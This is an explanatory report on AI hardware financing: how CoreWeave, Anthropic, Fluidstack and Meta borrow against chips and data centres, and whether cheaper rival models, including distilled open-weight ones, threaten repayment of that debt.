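# Will frontier AI models become commodities before the debt on their hardware is repaid?

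## How the price of AI models bears on loans for AI hardware

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) run their models on specialised chips in large data centres, and they and their suppliers now borrow to pay for a growing share of that equipment. Much of the borrowing is hardware-backed debt, which gives the lender a claim on the chips, servers or buildings, and on the contracts to use them, if the borrower fails to pay. These loans take years to repay, but competitors tend to match a frontier model (one of the most capable available at a given date) within months, and the price of any given level of ability falls several-fold a year.

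People disagree about whether cheap models endanger the loans. In November 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) named competition from cheaper models as a possible threat to the earnings investors expect from AI firms, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). The ECB counts more than $4 trillion of AI commitments off the books of the big technology companies, as Lichtenberg reported in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026). But a fall in model prices does not directly affect the debt, because AI customers, model developers, chip owners and lenders are mostly different parties with contracts between them.

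### Training, serving and selling a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to predict text. Developers set the parameters through training, in which chips process enormous quantities of text and code for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers slightly at each step to improve the predictions. Using the finished model to answer requests is called inference, or serving. A developer pays for training before the first sale, while inference costs recur because every request occupies chips and uses electricity.

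Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average somewhat less than an English word. The companies that develop models, usually called labs, sell subscriptions to individuals and charge programmers and businesses by the token. Anthropic, one of the two leading American labs along with OpenAI, listed its Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $50 per million output tokens (the text the model writes), according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors. The Chinese lab Moonshot charged $3 and $15 for Kimi K3 in July 2026, as 心怡 reported in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (2026), an article for the Chinese news site ifeng. A job with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost $1.50 on Claude Fable 5.1 and 45 cents on Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, which means Moonshot has published its parameters and any company with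 suitable chips can download and serve it.

A training run is one huge batch of computation that can happen far from any customer, so companies put training sites where power is plentiful, as Van Nieuwerburgh explains in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). Inference takes place while a user waits for the answer, which favours sites near cities. Van Nieuwerburgh prices a 200-megawatt training campus, with room for about two thousand racks of chips, at roughly $8.2 billion, of which $2.2 billion is for the building, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), uses a rule of thumb that equipment makes up three-quarters of the total cost. On either estimate, most of the money goes into equipment, which ages faster than the rest of the site, since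 the building and its grid connection can outlast several sets of chips.

### What would make a model a commodity

Commoditisation happens when buyers come to treat rival products as interchangeable, so that prices fall towards the cost of supply. Economists test for it by checking that buyers will switch sellers for a small saving, that new sellers can enter the market without great difficulty, and that the price is close to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit.

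AI models only partly pass these tests. On interchangeability, 心怡 cites a Stanford report in which the top four labs were within 25 points of each other on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. With a 25-point gap, voters would pick the higher-ranked model about 54 times in 100. But people may still prefer a model that scores lower on benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give Kimi K3 a higher benchmark score than Anthropic's Fable 5 in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, but say they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

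*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the leading labs never had much of an advantage in training data, since most of the data is public internet text that any team can process. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) is more cautious about how easily newcomers can enter the market, because a company that downloads a model's parameters still needs computing infrastructure, non-public data and the systems to serve customers.

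The marginal-cost test matters most for lenders. For a lab that rents its chips, the marginal cost of another million tokens includes the rent on the chips that produce them, but not the cost of training, which the lab has already paid. A lab that sells at marginal cost therefore recovers its chip rent but none of its training costs. That is very bad for the lab's shareholders, but the owner of the chips may still collect every payment due.

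If there are too many chips, owners competing for scarce customers may accept rents that cover their running costs but not their loan payments. Once a chip has been bought, running it costs only electricity and upkeep, and the loan payment is due whether or not the chip is used. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, 2026) describes the same squeeze on a company that serves models: token prices for any given level of intelligence keep falling, costs must fall at least as fast to preserve the return on capital, and a large part of those costs is the write-off of hardware already bought.

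So "AI is getting cheap" can mean three things, and they hurt different people:

- Old capability becomes cheap. The fixed-capability price, the lowest price at which anyone can buy a given level of performance, falls by about ten times a year on the estimate that Nicolas cites in *The moat is moot* (2026). A lab can live with this if its customers have moved on to a better model.
- The newest models become interchangeable. A lab without a lead has little to charge extra for, and its profit margin shrinks.
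- Chip time becomes cheap. The rental rate, which is the price of using one AI chip for an hour, determines what a lender's collateral can earn once the original customer has gone.

The price of a given AI capability, the profits of model makers and the rental rate of chips can each fall without the others. Software that gets more tokens from each chip makes old capability cheaper but may not change the chip's rental rate. If chips were scarce, a dozen labs selling identical models could compete away their profits while chip owners raised their rates. And a glut of chips could ruin chip owners even while one lab was far ahead of its rivals.

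*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats trained models and hardware as separate assets. It estimates that a model version loses value at 3.2 log points a year, which leaves about 4% of its value after twelve months. Newer versions from other firms take four-fifths of the share that a version loses, while price competition accounts for almost none of it. This suggests that a model loses income mainly because better models come out, and much less because of cheaper equivalents. A lab that keeps releasing better models can therefore keep paying rent on its hardware.

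### Who pays whom

In the simplest case, users pay a lab, the lab pays whoever owns the chips, and the owner pays the lenders. Anthropic's arrangements, detailed in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), follow this pattern closely. Anthropic has committed to lease more than a gigawatt of TPUs, AI chips designed by Google, for five years. It pays the rent to AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created to hold one deal's assets, contracts and debt apart from its sponsor. Lenders have committed $34.5 billion to the SPV to buy the chips, and the rent covers the interest and principal.

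A separate chain of payments covers the buildings. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, a company that supplies data-centre capacity, and Fluidstack rents space at five sites from project companies that have borrowed about $15.2 billion for construction. Both chains include a backstop, a third party's promise to cover specified losses or payments if the borrower or its customer fails. Broadcom, a supplier of the chips, backstops most of the chip debt, and Google backstops part of Fluidstack's rent.

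If a rival halves the price of a comparable model, Anthropic's revenue may drop, but its rent will not, because the lease fixes the amount. Anthropic would pay the rent first from its profit margin, then from its cash, then from any new money its investors provided. The SPV would lose income only if all of these ran out, or if the lease ended and Anthropic declined to renew it. Even then, the most protected lenders would lose money only if the backstop and the sale of the chips failed to cover what they were owed.

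These buffers are large, but small compared with the spending commitments. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Its commitments to buy computing came to roughly $800 billion. Its cash would cover about a sixth of that, and the rest has to come from future customers or investors.

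How much model prices affect a loan depends on the borrower. Labs are the most exposed, since selling access to models is their main business. When Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating, and they obtained computing through larger companies whose credit lenders already trusted. Anthropic's revenue grew from about $9 billion a year to more than $47 billion a year in five months, but Epoch AI makes the similar point that such growth, though impressive, is no substitute for a long record of steady cash flow.

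A neocloud, such as CoreWeave, is a company that mainly rents out AI chips. It can profit from serving anyone's model, open or closed, so a price war among labs doesn't directly harm it. It is vulnerable to falling rental rates and depends on a small number of customers. Microsoft alone supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, as Schmedders notes in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (2026). Lenders therefore consider the creditworthiness of a neocloud's customers. Rike and Buchanan's newsletter *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (2026) reports that CoreWeave pays about 7% on most of its debt because highly rated customers have signed the underlying contracts, while buyers of its ordinary bonds want 15% to 16%.

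Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. They have investment-grade ratings and earn most of their money from other businesses, so they could repay an AI loan even if AI earned less than expected. They used to pay for construction from their own cash flow, but by 2025 they were issuing more than $100 billion of bonds a year, most with terms above five years, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). They also borrow through special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), where the lender's protection depends on what the hyperscaler has promised the vehicle. Hyperscalers are also partly exposed to the labs, which are among the biggest customers of their cloud businesses.

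### Five clocks

Whether commoditisation reaches the debt depends on how several lengths of time compare.

| Clock | Typical length | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replication lag: from the first sale of a capability until a rival, usually open-weight, model matches it | About 5 to 6 months | Open-weight models catching Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on the benchmarks of Cloutier and colleagues |
| Chip generation | Roughly 1 to 2 years | Nvidia's successive data-centre chips |
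| Customer contract | About 4 to 5 years in large deals | Anthropic's five-year chip lease; Meta's four-year leases at its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana |
| Loan term | About 5 years, and over 20 for some bonds | An average of 4.7 years for private loans to AI-related companies, in Aldasoro and colleagues; Hyperion's bonds, which mature in 2049 |
| Building life | Decades | Fluidstack's ten-year lease at one site, with options for ten more |

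A five-year lease lasts at least ten times as long as rivals take to match a new model. They will probably match the model a lab is selling when it signs the lease within the first year, and all the parties know this. The lender is relying on the lab to keep releasing new models that people will pay for or, failing that, on someone else wanting the chips.

If the customer's contract lasts as long as the loan and the customer stays solvent, the lender can ignore the price of models. If the contract ends first, the borrower has to find a new customer, at the market rental rate, for chips that are by then several years old. Schmedders reports that one of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. That is long enough for Nvidia to release at least one more generation of chips. The gap is wider at Hyperion, where Meta may leave at the end of any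 four-year lease but the bonds run for two decades. Meta has promised to make up the difference if the property then sells for less than an agreed minimum, and the bondholders are relying on that promise as much as on the building.

### The two positions

Pessimists expect price competition to reduce the labs' income. Chinese companies sell models nearly as good as the leading American ones at a fraction of the price, and *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) concludes that frontier AI could become a low-margin business. Patience argues in *Edition 15* (2026) that the mere availability of open-weight models limits what a lab can charge, even if few customers use them. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) argues that closed labs will have to choose between selling a premium product to the minority who need it and accepting commodity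 margins in the mass market. Labs in that position could not honour hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments, and the owners of the chips would all need new customers at the same time.

Optimists about the loans argue that lower prices may hurt margins but bring in more demand, as Mills reported in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (2026), and that every additional token needs chip time. Nicolas accepts that individual models are commodities but denies that the labs are, so long as they stay ahead. 心怡 points out that cheap models hurt OpenAI and Anthropic and help Nvidia and Microsoft, which sell the computing. However, some of the demand comes from companies that finance one another's purchases, which, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns, makes the underlying demand hard to gauge.

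Both sides can find support in figures from the venture investor Tunguz. His *A Change in AI Strategy* (2026) reports that prices fell 41% while token use rose 50%. If the two numbers cover the same sales, the sellers of models took in about 11% less money, and use would have had to rise by nearly 70% to keep their revenue level. Whether the owners of chips gained depends on how many tokens each chip can produce in an hour. If that also rose by 50%, the extra use needed no extra chips.

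## How loans secured on AI hardware work and how long they run

Most loans for AI hardware depend on a customer having already signed a contract to pay for time on the chips. The lender then does not need to predict how many tokens the chips will produce or what those tokens will sell for. The chips serve as collateral, but lenders look first at who signed the contract and for how many years.

### From the first server to the last repayment

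CoreWeave's loan of March 2026 is a useful example because the company has published most of the terms. It is a delayed-draw term loan, in which the lenders committed $8.5 billion at the start and hand it over in stages. The borrower is a subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, which exists to carry out a single customer contract, according to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator. The customer is Meta, whose contracts are worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026).

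The subsidiary is an SPV that owns the servers. If it fails to pay, the lenders can seize substantially all its assets, but they have almost no claim on the rest of CoreWeave, which guarantees this debt only against specified "bad acts". The separation also protects the lenders, because CoreWeave's other creditors cannot easily reach the SPV's servers if CoreWeave goes bankrupt.

Meta has a take-or-pay contract, which means it pays for the capacity it reserves whether or not it uses it. If Meta switched to a model that needed half as many chips, it would owe the same amount. Customers also tend to pay 15% to 25% of the contract's value when they sign, according to Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), an investor's history of these loans. CoreWeave's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) gives upfront payments as the main reason its operating cash flow rose in 2025. These payments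 help cover the part of the hardware's cost that lenders will not finance. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, put the typical loan at 70% to 80% of the equipment's value.

The lenders release their money as CoreWeave buys and installs the machines, which keeps the debt from growing much faster than the collateral. CoreWeave can draw on the March loan until the end of June 2027 and pays a fee of 0.5% a year on the undrawn amount. The amount it can draw depends on the purchase price of the equipment and on forecasts of the project's cash earnings. The limit is about $7.5 billion at first, and the last billion becomes available only when the project is running steadily, according to CoreWeave's announcement of the loan.

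The borrower repays principal monthly, starting when the drawing period ends, or earlier for a data-centre site that misses its delivery date. The loan matures in March 2032, but the borrower should repay most of the principal well before then. The formula for the fixed interest rate uses a weighted average life of 3.14 years, which is the average time until the borrower repays each dollar of principal. Lenders prefer this schedule because it reduces the debt while the chips are still fairly new.

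Each month the SPV uses Meta's payments to cover running costs, interest and principal, and CoreWeave may take what is left. The SPV must hold about three months of these costs in reserve. It must also fix the interest rate on at least 95% of its floating-rate debt and hedge some of its power costs. Because income and most expenses are settled in advance, the main remaining risks are that Meta stops paying or that CoreWeave fails to deliver working machines.

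The lenders monitor the project through its debt cover ratio, which is the cash available for debt payments in a period divided by the payments due. After June 2027 the ratio must be at least 1.15. If $100 million falls due, the SPV must have $115 million left after running costs. With $110 million it could still pay in full, but it would break the agreement, and the lenders could demand early repayment. Some kinds of bad news about the customer contract also count as a default.

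The published terms contain no comparable test of the chips' resale value. Data Gravity searched the credit agreement for another CoreWeave loan, from August 2026, and found no mention of appraisals, residual value or loan-to-value ratios. It concludes that lenders have shifted their focus from the value of the hardware to the performance of the contract. That is a little too strong for the March loan, whose size still depends on what the equipment cost. But the original cost doesn't change when the price of used chips falls, so chip prices could drop a long way without breaching the disclosed terms, provided that Meta kept paying.

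### What CoreWeave pays its lenders

CoreWeave has arranged a series of these loans since 2023. Most charge the secured overnight financing rate (SOFR), a benchmark for dollar loans that was near 3.65% in mid-2026, plus a fixed number of percentage points called the spread. The effective rates below include fees and come from CoreWeave's (2026) report for the quarter that ended in March 2026.

| CoreWeave loan | Amount | Moody's rating | Points over SOFR | Effective rate, March 2026 | Customer contracts | Matures |
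|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0, August 2023 | $2.3 billion | – | 6 to 8.7 (Data Gravity's estimate) | 15% | Last to maturity | March 2028 |
| DDTL 2.0, May 2024 | $7.5 billion | – | – | 11% | Last to maturity | August 2030 |
| DDTL 2.1, 2025 | $3.0 billion, mostly undrawn money from DDTL 2.0 | – | 4.25 | 9% | Last to maturity | March 2031 |
| DDTL 4.0, March 2026 | $8.5 billion | A3 | 2.25 | 7% | Meta; last to maturity | March 2032 |
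| DDTL 5.0, May 2026 | $3.1 billion | Ba2 | 4.50 | – | Two customers below investment grade; last to maturity | November 2031 |
| DDTL 5.5, August 2026 | $2.6 billion | Ba2 | 5.50 | – | Several customers; about three years on average | September 2031 |

The fall from 15% to 7% partly reflects lenders growing more comfortable with chips as collateral. In 2023 CoreWeave was a former cryptocurrency miner, nobody had borrowed billions against AI chips before, and the lenders had to invent the terms. By 2025 the company could add a tranche to its 2024 loan at 4.25 percentage points over SOFR, which Zacks, an investment research firm, describes as far below the loan's original cost. Because the borrower, the lenders and the market all changed over those years, the decline doesn't show how much the customer affected the rate.

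The loans of March and May 2026 can be compared more directly because CoreWeave signed them about seven weeks apart, to buy the same kind of equipment, and they mature within five months of each other. Meta stands behind the March loan, which Moody's rated A3. It was the first loan of its kind with an investment-grade rating, according to an announcement from Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised on it (*Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility*, 2026). The May loan depends on "two large, non-investment grade customers", as CoreWeave (2026) described them, and Moody's rated it Ba2, five steps lower. Its spread is twice as wide, which would cost an extra $70 million a year on the full $3.1 billion.

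CoreWeave guaranteed all of the May debt, and the cover ratio must stay at or above 1.35, according to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) for May. The May lenders therefore have a claim on the parent company, which the March lenders lack, and a larger margin of cash. They still charged 2.25 percentage points more, and the obvious explanation is that the May loan depends on weaker customers.

Nishball and colleagues reach the same view by comparing interest rates. The fixed-rate part of the March loan, which was made to a CoreWeave subsidiary and secured on chips, costs about 5.9%. That is about 0.9 percentage points more than the yield on Meta's own five-year bonds (about 5.0%) and about four points less than the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds (about 10%). They interpret the 0.9 points as the price of the risk that CoreWeave will not deliver what Meta ordered. Part of it may instead be a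 reward for holding an unfamiliar kind of debt.

The pattern extends beyond CoreWeave. Lambda, a smaller neocloud, borrowed $926 million in August 2026 at 3 points over SOFR and highlighted its investment-grade customer when it announced the deal. Nebius, another neocloud, paid 2.5 points on $775 million in July. Data Gravity, which collected these figures, reports that lenders still quote 8 to 9 points to small neoclouds without such a customer. The customer affects the rate more than the chip does, although size and track record presumably explain some of the gap between Lambda and a start-up.

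Data Gravity also argues that the SPV structure alone saves CoreWeave several percentage points, because its unsecured notes cost more than its secured loans. CoreWeave's accounts only partly support this. At the end of March 2026, the unsecured notes had an effective rate of 10%, while the secured loans from 2025 cost 9% and the older ones 11% and 15%. Only the loan backed by Meta was three points cheaper than the unsecured notes. CoreWeave was paying about 9% on average across all its borrowing, which is higher than the 7% that Rike and Buchanan gave for most of its debt.

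### The loan that outlasts its contracts

Until August 2026, CoreWeave's customer contracts lasted at least as long as the loans that depended on them. The $2.6 billion August loan runs for about five years, but its customer contracts average about three, according to CoreWeave's announcement (2026). Schmedders pointed out this gap of roughly 24 months. The gap also contradicts Data Gravity's claim that the original design, in which contracted income repays the whole loan, has never changed.

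The three-year figure is an average, so some contracts probably end sooner. When one does, CoreWeave can renew it or rent the machines to another customer, subject to conditions in the loan agreement. A five-year loan of $2.6 billion at about 9%, repaid in equal monthly instalments, would still have about 45% of its principal, or nearly $1.2 billion, outstanding after three years. CoreWeave could reduce that balance by repaying faster at the start, but repayment of some of the debt would still depend on what customers will pay in 2029 for chips installed in 2026. The new rents would also have to keep the cover ratio at 1.35 or more.

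CoreWeave presented the deal as a sign that lenders trust the long-term value of Nvidia's chips. Shorter contracts also suit ordinary companies, which dislike five-year commitments. CoreWeave expects to charge these companies more per hour. If it does, the higher early rents could compensate lenders for some of the later uncertainty.

The lenders charged for that uncertainty, though it is hard to say how much. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that the banks first offered the loan to investors at 4.25 to 4.5 points over SOFR, no more than CoreWeave had paid in May. The banks evidently assumed at first that investors would accept shorter contracts without a higher rate. The loan closed at 5.5 points over SOFR, after the banks had also discussed selling it at 97 cents on the dollar instead of 99. The extra point over the May loan reflects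 investors' refusal, but also a market that had become more cautious over the summer. The customers also differ from those behind the May loan, and reportedly include Anthropic and two trading firms, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading.

No loan in the series has matured yet. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave still owed $1.44 billion on the 2023 loan, a little over 60% of the original amount, with two years to go. It had repaid $115 million in the previous three months. To repay the rest on time, it must average about $180 million a quarter, so either the instalments will grow or a lump sum will be due at the end. Servers from late 2023 will be more than four years old by then. CoreWeave must repay nearly half of its $25.1 billion total debt by the end of 2027.

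### The financing of Google's chips for Anthropic

Anthropic's lease of TPUs uses the same basic structure on a larger scale, with extra protection. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the $34.5 billion of lending to the SPV, with Blackstone and several banks. The lenders will release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year as the racks arrive. Around $24 billion is due to be released by the summer of 2027.

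Epoch AI describes how the lenders divided the debt into three tranches, which are groups of investors with different rights to the SPV's money:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

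If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Investors receive the proceeds of a sale, and Broadcom then makes up any shortfall on A1 and A2, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Broadcom's exposure grows as the racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays. Broadcom lends none of the money, but it accepts the risk because it earns more when customers install more TPUs.

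The collateral protects the B investors much less, so they rely mostly on Anthropic's promise to pay. The other two tranches make up 87% of the debt, so if all three shrink at the same pace, a sale of the racks would have to raise more than 87% of the outstanding debt before the B investors received anything. The racks might sell for that much in a strong market soon after delivery, but it would be unwise to count on that if Anthropic failed, which would probably happen at a bad time for the whole industry.

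Their 8.5% is therefore one of the few available prices for that promise. The B tranche pays 2.75 points more than A2. Epoch AI treats this gap as the most that Broadcom's backstop could be worth to investors, because the gap also compensates the B investors for being last in line. It gives a rough idea of how likely investors thought a default was. If a default cost the B investors everything and the A2 investors nothing, the extra interest would offset a default risk of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over the five-year lease. Investors usually want more than their expected losses, so they may have thought the risk was lower, unless they expected to recover a good part of their money from the racks.

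CoreWeave's August loan allows only a rough comparison. It costs about 9.2%, or 5.5 points over SOFR, and Anthropic is reportedly one of the customers behind it. Investors seem to have wanted roughly 8.5% to 9% when they relied on Anthropic or similar customers, and under 6% when Meta or Broadcom backed the debt. The type of hardware seems to have made little difference to the interest rate, though one deal involved CoreWeave's servers and the other Google's TPUs.

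The B tranche shows, as Epoch AI argues, that institutions will lend to Anthropic on the strength of its own payments. But it makes up only 13% of the total, and the other $30 billion came with a promise from Broadcom. The transaction doesn't show whether Anthropic could have borrowed the full amount without that promise, at 8.5% or any other interest rate.

### The buildings for Anthropic's chips

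Separate loans totalling $15.2 billion pay for the data centres at Fluidstack's five sites, which will house the chips. The loans range from $1.3 billion for the Abernathy site to $5.7 billion for Meridian Arc. Together, the sites will have 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. At each site, a developer contributes the land, the power connection and the permits, and a project company builds and owns the data centre.

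The building lenders take the risk that construction will be late or unfinished, which the TPU lenders mostly avoid. A TPU lender releases money when racks arrive, whereas the building lenders advanced theirs before construction, and rent starts only when the buildings are ready. The developer TeraWulf, which has borrowed $3.2 billion for its Lake Mariner site, has promised to pay whatever it takes to finish construction there.

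Google's support at Lake Mariner takes effect when the corresponding lease begins. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf. Google protects the lenders against part of their losses at all five sites, though the details vary.

The Lake Mariner debt has an interest rate of 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 tranche of the TPU deal, even though a building with a large power connection should remain useful far longer than a rack of chips. Epoch AI attributes the high rate to possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support. Lenders charged less on the TPU deal, whose chips will be old in five years, because Broadcom's promise was firmer than Google's and they released the money only once equipment was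 delivered.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Meta's two-gigawatt Hyperion site has the longest-term debt of the three large deals and the shortest commitments from its customer. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, then issued $27 billion of bonds in October 2025, which cover about 90% of the project's roughly $30 billion cost. Standard & Poor's rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own rating.

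The money pays for buildings and power, and probably very little of it goes to chips. Ten times Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a 200-megawatt site is $26 billion for the building and power, or $82 billion with computing equipment. Hyperion's budget is fairly close to the lower figure. The bondholders are therefore relying on an asset that can last until 2049, and they have little direct interest in the resale value of any particular generation of chips.

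Meta's leases begin in 2029, when the site should open, and run in five consecutive four-year periods. At each renewal date, starting in 2033, Meta can give up all or part of the campus. The venture then offers the property for sale, and Meta guarantees it a minimum price. If the minimum were $20 billion and a buyer paid $14 billion, Meta would owe $6 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh considers this arrangement nearly as good for lenders as a long lease, provided that Meta can still pay any shortfall when it is due.

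Hyperion's debt cover ratio is reportedly near 1.12, so the rent exceeds the debt payments by only about 12%. That margin would be thin for a building with many small tenants, but it is tolerable here because Meta's rent is fixed by contract and Meta's credit is very strong. CoreWeave's lenders also accepted a lower ratio for a stronger customer, requiring at least 1.15 when the customer was Meta and 1.35 when the customers were weaker companies. A better customer therefore allows a borrower to take on more debt for the same income. The CoreWeave figures are minimums and Hyperion's is an expected level, so they are not strictly comparable.

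Meta pays higher rent in exchange for the freedom to leave and for keeping the debt off its balance sheet. The bonds yield 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the extra interest, which Meta covers through its rent, will exceed $5 billion over the life of the bonds. Current accounting rules don't require Meta to show the future leases or the guarantee on its balance sheet, even though it is certain to have to pay for one or the other. Moody's counts $970 billion of lease commitments across the hyperscalers, of which $660 billion does not appear on their balance sheets.

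Cheaper AI models pose little direct threat to these bonds, since Meta can pay the rent from its advertising revenue. They would matter if they led Meta to want less computing in 2033 or later. The bondholders would then depend on Meta's guarantee, which it might have to honour when other companies were also giving up data centres and buyers were scarce.

### What each deal assumes about time

| Deal | Length of the debt and the customer's commitment | What the lenders expect | Who pays if they are wrong |
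|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March 2026 | Loan matures in March 2032; Meta's contract lasts as long | CoreWeave installs the machines on time and Meta pays until the end | The SPV's lenders, who have almost no claim on CoreWeave |
| CoreWeave, August 2026 | Loan lasts about five years; contracts average three | Chips about three years old will still earn enough rent to repay the balance | CoreWeave under its guarantee, then the lenders |
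| Anthropic's TPUs | Five years of rent repay the debt | Anthropic can afford the rent for five years, through many new generations of models | B investors first; Broadcom covers most losses on A1 and A2 |
| Lake Mariner | Ten-year lease, with two possible five-year extensions | TeraWulf finishes on time and Fluidstack pays once the buildings open | TeraWulf before completion; Google for part of the rent after it; then the lenders |
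| Hyperion | Bonds mature in 2049; Meta commits for four years at a time from 2029 | Meta renews, or can make up the guaranteed value if it leaves | Meta, then Beignet's owners and bondholders |

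## How rivals match a leading model and how long it takes

An open-weight model will probably match Anthropic's newest model within two to eight months, long before Anthropic's five-year lease of TPUs ends. Much of that range comes from the choice of test. Researchers have placed the same open-weight model two to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private.

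### How a capability spreads

Some of the knowledge rivals need is public. Universities and several Chinese labs publish their methods, and anyone can study how an open-weight model is built. DeepSeek, one of these Chinese labs, has published techniques that reduce the memory a model needs and make part of its training cheaper. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the leading labs read the same papers.

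Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French lab, but higher pay draws many to the leading labs. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI doubts that publication and job moves help the followers much more than the leaders.

Rivals can learn a lot from a product even if its developer publishes nothing. They learn that something is possible, which makes it worth spending money on, and they can study how the product behaves. AlphaFold 2 is Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew only the outline of its design but came close to reproducing it within seven months. Their version scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original.

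Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, spread in a similar way. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, and several labs had their own within months. Epoch AI heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. If that is true, most of the delay came from training a model and turning it into a product, rather than from working out the method.

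Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A lab sends many tasks to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single token the teacher writes, but outsiders normally see only the text. Labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

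Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, doesn't take much text. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, MiniMax collected more than 100 billion tokens. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company has a commercial interest in the matter.

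Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. R1 scored 97% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from it scored 94% and 62%. One with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 84% on MATH but only 34% on GPQA, where random guessing gives 25%. Models learn long tasks largely through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that a rival has to carry out for itself. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for much but not all of a tenfold disadvantage in computing.

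Followers also benefit as better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.2. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computation to train as GPT-5, though its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Some of the saving may have come from distillation. The leaders can also use the better methods to train still more capable models.

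Epoch AI assumes that a lab that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would still need about three months to train its own. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu spend more of their computing on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have a lot to work out for themselves.

In *being second best in the agi race just got way cheaper*, ignacyr recounts that a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5 but gave the public no proof. Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the two releases were too few to train such a model. That is a good argument about the main training run, but a lab can use distilled answers in the final stage of training, which is much shorter.

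### Why one model has two lags

The usual way to measure the lag is to find when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and 93 days by 3 December.

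Both figures are right. People waited 64 days for a downloadable model as good as Fable 5.1, and on 3 December the best downloadable model was 93 days out of date. The second figure grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better downloadable model, and then it drops. Its average over several months is therefore longer than the typical lag at release.

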